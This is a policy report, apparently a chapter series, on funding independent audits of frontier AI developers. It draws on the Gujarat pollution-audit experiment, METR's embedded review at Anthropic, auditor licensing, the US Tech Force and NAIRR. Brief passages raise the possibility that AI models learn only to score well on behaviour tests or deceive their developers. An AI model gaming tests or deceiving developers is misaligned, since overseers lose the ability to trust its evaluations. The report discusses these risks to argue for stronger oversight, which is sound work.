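Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the re-check readings. Auditors evidently chose numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

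The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent, leaving roughly 5 percent of readings falsely reported as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors. Some misreporting continued, with readings for smoke particles still clustering below the limit more than they should have.

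Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped those readings, the reduction was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

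Honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, probably because the regulator punished only extreme violations severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent above the limit, it did so in under 10 percent.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost society about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, a figure based mostly on uncertain estimates of the damage that pollution does. They tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody re-checked them, and re-checks would do little if auditors still needed the plants' goodwill to be hired again.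 Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped by itself. The two-year experiment may also have been too short to reveal the system's weaknesses, since the re-checkers could eventually start colluding with the auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

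### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives should apply to AI. An auditor of language models has the same reasons to please a client as an auditor of dye factories, and probably more, because there are so few clients. Gujarat also shows that licensing is not enough. The regulator could already withdraw auditors' certificates, but that threat had little effect while nobody repeated their measurements.

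Measurement is much harder to transfer to AI. A re-check works in a factory because two teams can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests are nearly as repeatable, since two teams could give the same saved version of a model the same hacking exercises and expect similar scores. But they would first have to agree on how much text the model may process, because the British institute's results depended heavily on that limit.

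There is no agreed measure of the risk that people lose control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works on evaluations at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) therefore argues that outside investigators should work more like scientists than accountants, and publish as much of their evidence as possible so that others can judge both the risk and the investigators.

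In Gujarat, a bonus for matching the re-check rewarded accuracy because the re-check was close to the truth. But two honest and competent AI auditors could reach different conclusions about whether a model might deceive its developer, so a bonus for agreeing would reward both for repeating the conventional view. It would be safer for a government to pay auditors a fixed fee and judge them on whether their methods and evidence hold up when another team examines them.

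The number of companies also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 34 to 42 audit firms, enough for random assignment and spot checks to work statistically. If six frontier developers each had two audits a year, re-checking 20 percent would mean two or three re-checks a year, and a company could go years without one. With so few audits, a government could afford to re-check them all. It should also assign auditors for longer than a year, because they need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial audits.

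Another weakness of voluntary audits is that companies can skip them. Even in the factory experiment, roughly 30 percent of the sampled plants submitted no audit report each year, although most were legally required to, and there are signs that especially dirty plants stayed out under the old system. An AI developer with no legal requirement can opt out more easily. If it withdraws from a pilot like METR's, the public may never know it took part.

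### An evaluator inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators lasting access to the company, similar to what its employees have. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators station in banks. A month later, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR was receiving this access.

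METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

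The work amounts to about half a person-year. A technical employee costs the American testing centre $350,000 a year, and at that rate the work would cost a government less than $200,000.

METR published the results on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

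The estimate is uncertain, but no government could have made it from public information. The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning.

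### Who decides what the public can read

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed.

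On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full METR report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Three days later, at a hearing with Prime Minister Burnham, Byrne said the missing evidence was about AI safety, although the report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Burnham did not say whether the government would seek the full text.

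Anthropic refused the request on the day of the deadline. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

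Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day, asking for a confidential copy of the material by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing it, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish. If the evidence explains how to make AI research faster, publishing it could intensify the race that worries both the company and the committee. That risk is a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from everyone in government. The AI Security Institute already handles unreleased models and would be better able than a committee of MPs to understand the full report. It could then tell Parliament whether the redactions conceal anything that should change the conclusions.

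If an audit were publicly funded, the auditor's contract could settle in advance who receives the full report and who decides on redactions. The auditor would give the complete report to a government body with secure systems. The company could propose redactions to the public version, but an official would decide on them. Developers would have to agree to these terms unless a law required them. The EU is in the best position because the Commission can demand documents from a developer and could probably obtain much of METR's evidence.

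METR has won better terms over time. Some companies used to require review and approval of its evaluation reports before publication. For the pilot with four developers, the companies could remove confidential details but could not veto the industry-wide report. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic showed it both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public was missing (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). But companies conceded each of these terms, and a company under more pressure might not do so again.

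### Whether embedded evaluators can be independent

The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, and rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. Supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot expel them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also counts the free tokens as a form of payment, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with staff from some AI developers.

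Gyges's case about METR's funding is weaker. METR has received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always intended for METR but admits to having no proof.

METR's published reviews are evidence against the charge that it is too friendly with AI companies to criticise them. It told the public that Anthropic had miscounted a survey and that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold. The Gujarat results also suggest that incentives matter a great deal even when auditors are close to their clients, since the same audit firms became more honest under different rules. Gyges is right, however, that METR lacks authority. It found something important but could not show the public most of its evidence,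 and it had no power to insist on disclosure.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) has since proposed putting such access into law, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. This would answer the strongest part of Gyges's criticism if the law also stopped developers from choosing or dismissing the evaluators. If developers kept that power, the law would create a large new market with the same conflict of interest as the one in Gujarat.

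Evaluators inside several companies would also attract spies and thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March of that year, attackers stole a key for accessing publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, and it has increased its security spending. A government that funds auditors would have to fund their security too, because one break-in could expose the secrets of every company they have audited.

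### Licensed verifiers and self-regulation

Several American proposals would leave audits to private bodies and limit the state to overseeing them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise private organisations to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, because Ball, a policy researcher, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough.

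The plan would need little public money, and the legal protection gives companies a reason to take part. Its main danger is that certifiers would compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Ball recognises this "race to the bottom" risk and includes safeguards, but they would need to include independent re-checks to be convincing. Without these, the government would have trouble telling whether a cheap certifier is efficient or careless. The legal protection also makes certification mistakes more serious, because people harmed by a badly certified model could lose the right to compensation.

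Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would require each frontier developer to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also proposed a system to rate and assign evaluators, so that companies could not pick the most lenient. Assigning evaluators this way is close to the Gujarat reform. But if the developer pays the evaluator, the fee is itself a financial tie, and payment from a central pool would remove that tie.

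OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal specified how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk or who would assess it. Policymakers would have to build most of what the system needed to work.

Anthropic's draft legislation drew similar criticism in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential version that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that it would not require evaluators to hold a licence. The criticism is fair, because without a licensing requirement it is hard for a government to exclude evaluators who are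 incompetent or have close ties to the company. However, Gujarat's certified auditors show that licensing achieves little unless someone re-checks the auditors' findings.

An industry organisation could also do the supervising. The White House's AI task force may let developers set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have had such a body for decades. It can examine and fine its members, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI could use developers' fees instead of taxpayers' money to run a central audit pool and hire people at industry wages. But only six companies are in the White House's agreement on AI, so each member would be powerful, and all would gain from lenient standards. The body would need a regulator above it with enough technical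 staff to notice when it was failing.

American accounting offers a stronger model. After a series of corporate scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. But Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors, which left the basic conflict of interest in place. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but this was not adopted.

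### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

Britain has chosen to increase the supply of auditors. In September 2025 the science department published its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which covers "assurance", a broad term for checking that an AI system works as its supplier claims. The department planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills auditors need and work out what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test AI systems.

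The fund equals about two months of the AI Security Institute's basic budget. Most of the likely customers are ordinary businesses, which might want to know whether a recruitment tool is biased or a medical chatbot is reliable. Better methods and more trained people would eventually help with frontier audits too, but the fund does not give auditors access to frontier developers. A code of ethics also does not remove the commercial pressure on an auditor whose client can hire someone else next year.

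### What public money could pay for

The cost estimate for the pool is based on two audits a year at each of six developers. The lower figure is for audits that each take as much staff time as METR's stay at Anthropic, and the higher figure is for audits that take five times as much.

| What the state pays for | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central audit pool | Developers can reward a lenient auditor with more work | Access and publication, unless a law or contract covers them | $2 million to $11 million a year |
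| Accreditation | Auditors may lack skills or have close ties to the developer | False or careless reports that nobody checks | A small licensing office |
| Re-checks | Auditors can cut corners or hide bad results | Questions with no agreed measure | Up to as much again as the pool |
| Training and new methods | There are too few auditors and too few good tests | Who chooses and pays the auditor | £11 million for Britain's fund |

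The figures for the pool cover only staff, at the American centre's rates. Secure offices, computing and higher wages would raise the cost, but even $30 million a year would be small for any of the governments involved, and a levy on developers could pay for it. As long as developers cannot influence which auditor they get or how much that auditor earns, it matters little whether the money comes from them or from taxpayers.

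The pool and the re-checks should come before accreditation, because Gujarat lacked both when its certified auditors were filing false reports. Training takes longer but has to start early, because an organisation of about 35 people cannot station staff permanently at six companies, and a random draw means little with only two or three qualified auditors. Until more auditors are trained, a government could assign the existing ones in rotation and use its own testing body for the re-checks. The British institute has the staff to do this now, but its American counterpart would need more money.

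None of this would work well if developers could refuse to admit auditors. A government without the legal power to compel audits could make them a condition of selling AI to the state, but a company could decline the contract if the audit threatened something worth more to it. In the EU, the Commission can compel a company to admit outside experts. It could use its existing powers to set up the first central pool for AI audits, and start by auditing the developers whose answers to its August requests were the least convincing.

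## The US Tech Force and earlier efforts to hire technical staff into government

The US Tech Force is a federal programme that places software engineers, data analysts and project managers in government departments, usually for two years. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, launched it in December 2025 with a goal of 1,000 recruits. About 500 were at work by mid-November 2026. An earlier hiring drive under President Biden brought in about 250 AI specialists, most of whom had left by the spring of 2025.

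### Why departments need their own experts

A testing body can discover that a model is easy to trick or good at hacking, but ordinary departments decide whether the tax authority buys it, what the contract says, and what rules a hospital must follow when using it. A department without technical staff has to rely on the seller's advice.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot to answer claimants' questions. The supplier will probably replace the underlying model several times during the contract, and each version may behave differently. An official who doesn't know this may sign the supplier's standard terms instead of asking for the right to test every new version before claimants use it, records of its errors, and a practical way to switch suppliers.

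Officials also need technical skill to interpret test reports. The British institute's hacking results depended heavily on how much text a model was allowed to process. A security official who saw only a result from a test with a low limit, and did not know to ask about the limit, would badly underestimate the threat. Someone drafting a rule could make a similar mistake by requiring suppliers to test their models without specifying how much effort they must put into the tests.

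### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that started a "National AI Talent Surge". The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) lists three purposes for it: using AI in public services, building the capacity to write and enforce AI policy, and supporting research.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave departments two ways to hire faster. Under direct-hire authority, they could skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. About 30 percent of job advertisements for AI roles used this authority. Departments could also hire temporary staff for up to four years under an exception to the normal hiring rules, and adjust the qualifications they asked for.

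By the end of March 2024 the drive had produced at least 172 hires, more than 150 recruited directly by departments and the rest through fellowship programmes. The departments planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and reported needing a further 350. These totals exclude the Defense Department, which had much larger hiring plans. The task force also counted "AI-enabling" staff such as lawyers, programme managers and technical recruiters.

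In the month after the order, applications to the fellowship programmes for AI roles rose by an average of 288 percent. According to Lawfare, the White House reported in October 2024 that it had hired 250 AI practitioners.

*Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reported, citing former officials, that the Trump administration had dismissed most of the AI experts hired under Biden. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit about 250 of them, estimated that only about 10 percent were still employed, according to TechStory, which would be around 25 people. Her estimate is not an official count, but it fits what the other officials described.

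Time reported that the recruits had used AI to shorten Social Security waiting times, simplify tax filing and help veterans follow their medical care. These projects are useful, but closer to the task force's first purpose than to its second.

The losses extended well beyond AI specialists, and about 20,000 technologists left the federal government in 2025. In March, the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, closed 18F, the government's in-house technology consultancy. The Defense Digital Service closed after mass resignations, and the tax authority had lost more than 2,000 technology workers by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

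Some of Biden's structures outlasted the staff. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that the Trump administration kept the departments' chief AI officers and their inventories of AI uses. But a chief AI officer with no engineers has to get technical advice elsewhere, most obviously from a supplier.

The dismissals may also have made later recruitment harder. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the national AI office under Biden, expected many people to "think twice" about working for the government. In April 2026, the US testing centre's new director was removed after four days, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

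### How many people Tech Force has hired

Eight months after the reported dismissals, the administration began recruiting technologists again. OPM advertises the jobs and screens the applicants, but each department chooses, employs and pays its own recruits.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Goal of 1,000 recruits, possibly by the end of March |
| May 2026 | 180 to 200 hired, 10 at work |
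| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| November 2026 | About 500 at work |

FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) attributes the November figure to Kupor, OPM's director. He now aims to reach 1,000 by the end of the year, which would mean doubling the total in about six weeks. Even then, Tech Force would have replaced only one in twenty of the technologists who left in 2025.

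Hiring was delayed even though the programme had many candidates. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. On 2 June, Kupor (2026) told departments in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that they could choose from 911 Tech Force candidates OPM had already assessed: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. Yet only about 60 recruits had started work that month.

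The departments were slower than OPM. Kupor explained in Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) that their personnel offices were not used to hiring from a central list and were unsure which rules applied. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that bringing in people already selected took too long. Another senior technology official, Pete Waterman, wrote publicly that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and the government temporarily put him on leave.

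*US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, predicted several of these problems. It suggests giving recruits interim security clearances so that they can start earlier, because full clearances typically take two to six months or more. It also cites the Presidential Management Fellows, an older programme in which OPM selected finalists and departments decided whether to hire them. Over ten years, on average, half the finalists never got a federal job. Departments had to pay OPM an $8,000 fee for each finalist they hired, which probably deterred some departments from hiring.

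Tech Force depends on departments' budgets too. Recruits earn $150,000 to $200,000 a year, so 500 of them cost $75 million to $100 million in salaries alone. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) gives a lower range, about $130,000 to $195,000, because OPM originally expected to hire at two grades. By June, all three groups of candidates were at the higher grade, GS-14, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

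Tech Force pay is generous for people at the start of their careers. The US Digital Corps, the previous programme for young technologists, paid its fellows in Washington a starting salary of $86,000. The Digital Corps also led to a permanent government job, while Tech Force recruits are not necessarily expected to stay. One person familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience normal for their grade, and wondered how their pay would affect the morale of their new colleagues.

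### Whether recruits oversee AI companies

Tech Force mainly helps the government use technology. OPM announced it as a programme to "modernize the federal government", and its listed project types are AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. LawAI notes that the list does not include testing or monitoring AI models.

OPM planned to use some Tech Force recruits to look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. It added a focus on cybersecurity in April 2026, and in December it was seeking engineers who could use AI to protect critical government systems (Curi, 2026, *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems*). The Pentagon has its own branch of the programme, called War Force.

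OPM told government lawyers that recruits would work on "discrete technology projects and not in policymaking positions". The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a legal opinion on recruits' shareholdings, relied partly on that assurance. If a department used recruits to write rules for AI companies, that part of the opinion's reasoning would no longer apply.

The programme could still include oversight work. The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, is participating, and LawAI recommends adding model evaluation to the list of projects, partly because it would attract good applicants. The obstacle is money, since 50 recruits at the centre's usual cost of $350,000 per technical employee would cost $17.5 million a year, more than the centre's entire annual allocation from Congress.

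Engineers who install AI tools learn where a model fails, what it really costs to run and which of the seller's claims were exaggerated. This knowledge helps with oversight, and they can use it when they negotiate the next contract. But a large private customer learns the same things, and installing a chatbot in the housing department reveals nothing about a developer's unreleased models or security incidents.

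The programme could also increase the government's dependence on its suppliers. Once a department has built its daily work around one company's model, it has more to lose from a dispute with that company. Recruits could limit this dependence by designing systems that work with several models, but only if their managers ask them to.

### What it would cost to pay specialists more

Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood compare federal and industry pay in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. They put the median pay of a software engineer in the AI industry at over $500,000 a year. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects reports of pay, and seems to refer to Anthropic.

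A software engineer in the middle of the Tech Force pay range earns $175,000 a year, so someone who left a $500,000 job for a two-year term would give up about $650,000. A typical recruit would give up less, because a recent graduate would not usually earn the median salary at Anthropic. The federal offer may even be attractive to graduates whose alternative is an ordinary software company. The pay gap matters most for experienced people, who are the ones a department needs to judge a developer's claims.

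The law limits how far departments can close this gap. In 2025 ordinary federal salaries could not exceed $195,200, and bonuses could bring total pay only to $250,600. OPM can let certain critical positions go above that limit.

The table shows what a special pay scale would cost for 100 specialists, roughly the number of technical staff at the British institute. It counts salaries only.

| Yearly pay per specialist | Total for 100 | Extra cost compared with Tech Force |
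|---|---|---|
| $175,000 (middle of the Tech Force range) | $17.5 million | None |
| $250,600 (federal limit including bonuses) | $25.1 million | $7.6 million |
| $350,000 | $35 million | $17.5 million |
| $500,000 (AI industry median) | $50 million | $32.5 million |

Matching the industry median would cost an extra $32.5 million a year, about what OpenAI took in every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. This is a small sum for a government, but more than three times the US testing centre's annual allocation. Matching the median is probably unnecessary, because the British institute has recruited over 100 technical people without matching company pay, and many AI researchers choose an employer partly for its mission. A pay scale that reached $350,000 for the most experienced people, with most specialists earning less, would cost well under $17.5 million extra a year.

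Higher pay would not have sped up Tech Force's hiring much, though, because in June it had 15 approved candidates for every recruit who had started work. A special pay scale makes sense for a small number of senior experts whom the government cannot otherwise attract, and it should come with a faster way to hire them.

### The dispute over company staff in government

Tech Force has about 40 partner companies. The original 29 included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. OPM later announced nine more, including Cisco and Scale AI. Neither list includes Anthropic.

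The companies train recruits and have committed to considering them for jobs afterwards (Fortune, 2025). They can also nominate their own engineering managers, who take unpaid leave to lead Tech Force teams and can then return to the company. OPM wanted more than 100 such managers, but in May 2026 only three or four were in the process of joining.

#### The rules on shares

Managers on leave can keep their shares and continue to receive stock that the company awarded them earlier. Technology companies usually pay employees partly in shares, delivered in instalments over several years. Federal law forbids officials to accept outside pay for their government work, so OPM asked whether these instalments would break the law. The Justice Department addressed the question in its March 2026 opinion.

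The Justice Department concluded that they generally would not, because the employee had earned the shares before entering government. It attached conditions, including that the company should make any discretionary award before deciding whom to nominate and should treat people on government leave no better than people on comparable leave for other jobs. The opinion assumed a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customer and did not consider start-ups, so it is less useful for people from young AI companies.

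The lawyers also did not address the larger problem, which is that another law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. At OPM's request, they assumed that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their own company.

#### The case for short tours

In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argues that the government has forced people into a false choice between careers in public service and business. Federal employees make up less than 2 percent of the American workforce, so a government that hires only career officials misses most of the available talent. Kupor, who used to work in venture capital, calls it "unworkable" to make recruits forfeit their unvested shares.

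The argument is stronger for AI because knowledge of it goes out of date quickly. An engineer who left an AI developer last month knows things that a career official who last built software ten years ago does not, such as how companies actually test their models and which safeguards are mostly for show. The British institute relies on this kind of knowledge, since several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they left those companies, whereas a Tech Force manager is still employed by one.

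#### The case against

The difference in pay makes that continuing tie important. For example, an engineer might earn $500,000 a year at a company, half of it in shares awarded earlier. On leave, the engineer loses the salary but still receives $250,000 a year in shares, plus $175,000 from the government. The total is only $75,000 less than before, so the arrangement works well for recruitment. But almost 60 percent of the engineer's income then depends on the company, at least until the old awards run out.

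Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, would have rejected the arrangement. "You're giving advice on technology and artificial intelligence, and you have artificial intelligence stock," he told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government was replacing its own staff with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer".

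Staying out of decisions about one's own company only partly resolves conflicts of interest, and it works better in some jobs than in others. A manager from Uber could rebuild a benefits database without affecting Uber. A manager from OpenAI could not help a department choose between ChatGPT and Claude, or comment on a rule for frontier developers, because decisions about competitors also affect OpenAI. If the department enforced this restriction strictly, it would lose the manager's advice on the subjects they knew best.

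The rule is also aimed at managers, while most recruits are young engineers with no company to return to. About 40 companies have promised to consider them for jobs after two years. A recruit who hopes to work at one of those companies has a reason not to annoy it, but such a general hope is much harder to regulate than a shareholding.

The lawyers made these predictions before any managers had started, and one of them, Michael Fallings, said the arrangement was hard to judge until people were in place. The best measured evidence from a comparable setting is the Gujarat experiment, in which the same audit firms reported more honestly when factories no longer chose and paid them. Factory auditors are not civil servants, and the reform included other changes, but the result suggests that people who check companies respond strongly to whoever controls their next job.

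Managers on leave from partner companies could build software, train officials and run projects that have little to do with their employer. People who write AI contracts, test models or draft rules should have left their companies and sold their shares in them. LawAI proposes letting recruits who complete their term apply for permanent federal jobs without competing against the public. The proposal is meant to keep good people, but a realistic prospect of staying in government would also make them less dependent on the partner companies.

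### Proposals for a reserve and a special hiring authority

The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give Tech Force $50 million, which would let OPM pay a third of each recruit's salary. That amount would cover a third of the pay for 1,000 recruits earning $150,000 each. The subsidy would make recruits cheaper for departments and could help move candidates off OPM's list, but it would not speed up slow clearances.

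It also proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve. Reservists would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year, under an existing category for temporary officials. The Pentagon would try the idea first, with $100 million for pay and security clearances. Since 130 days is about half a working year, a reservist paid at an annual rate of $500,000 would cost $250,000. The money could pay for up to 400 such reservists, or fewer after paying for clearances.

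A reserve would give the government access to people who would never leave a developer for two years. They could be valuable in an emergency, for example if a newly released model could break into military networks. But a reserve would worsen the conflict of interest, because reservists would move back and forth between the company and the government within the same year. They would also carry knowledge in both directions, and a company would like to know what the Pentagon plans to buy and which weaknesses it has found in competitors' models.

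The institute's plan for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" is better suited to oversight. It would let the head of an agency, or its chief AI officer, hire up to 20 experts without following the normal recruitment rules and pay them more than staff in comparable posts. The Pentagon already has a similar authority for experts in general. If five agencies each hired the full 20, they would employ 100 specialists, at a cost in the lower half of the table above. Twenty people are enough to review an agency's main AI contracts and explain test results to its leaders.

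Salvador and colleagues also argue that strong job protection discourages departments from hiring, because managers fear they will be unable to dismiss anyone. That may be true of ordinary posts, but the government had the opposite problem with AI specialists in 2025, when it lost most of its recruits within months. An expert who can be dismissed at will would also find it hard to tell a minister that a favoured company's product is unsafe. Congress could address both concerns by giving these experts fixed terms of about four years and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or poor work. It would also need to fund the posts for the full term, because everyone now in Tech Force is on a two-year contract and due to leave by the end of 2028, weeks before the next president takes office.

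## The National AI Research Resource: computing power for US researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers at American universities and non-profits free computing time, along with data, AI models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent. Unlike Tech Force, which brings technical people into government, NAIRR supports experts who work for neither the government nor an AI company. But AI companies and their suppliers donate a good part of the resources it offers.

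### Why independent experts lack computing power

The clearest way to measure how much private text a language model memorises during training is to train several models on known data, add the private text for only some of them, and compare the results. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for research on memorisation, took 200,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 GPUs (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). A university researcher with four such chips would have needed almost six years.

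Without that much computing power, the researcher can study models that a company has chosen to release, ask a developer for special access, or work for one. The government then has few people to consult who know large models well and do not depend on a developer.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compares university and company research using 650 notable machine learning models. Among the quarter of models that used the most computing power for their time, the share produced by university labs fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent by the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers produced around 81 percent of these models in 2022.

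Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. Academics have responded by studying models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Companies therefore influence what outsiders study by choosing what to release. Besiroglu and colleagues expect universities to do less of the critical testing of influential models.

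Academics build a small share of the largest models, and lack of money is only part of the reason. Large computing clusters need specialist engineers, whom university research groups rarely employ. Many academics also prefer questions that need little computing power.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found less of a divide. They reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. More computing power was associated with more citations, but it had no strong correlation with whether the research took place in a university or a company. Both results could be right, because a review of published papers misses the work companies keep secret.

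The newest figures still show a wide gap between companies and universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none that originated in a university. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. This is probably the survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which asked academics about both.

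### From a $2.6 billion plan to a pilot

In 2020 Congress told NSF and the White House science office to form a task force on a national AI research resource. The task force had 12 technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations, including an executive from Google's cloud business. In its final report in early 2023, it proposed building the resource in phases for $2.6 billion over six years.

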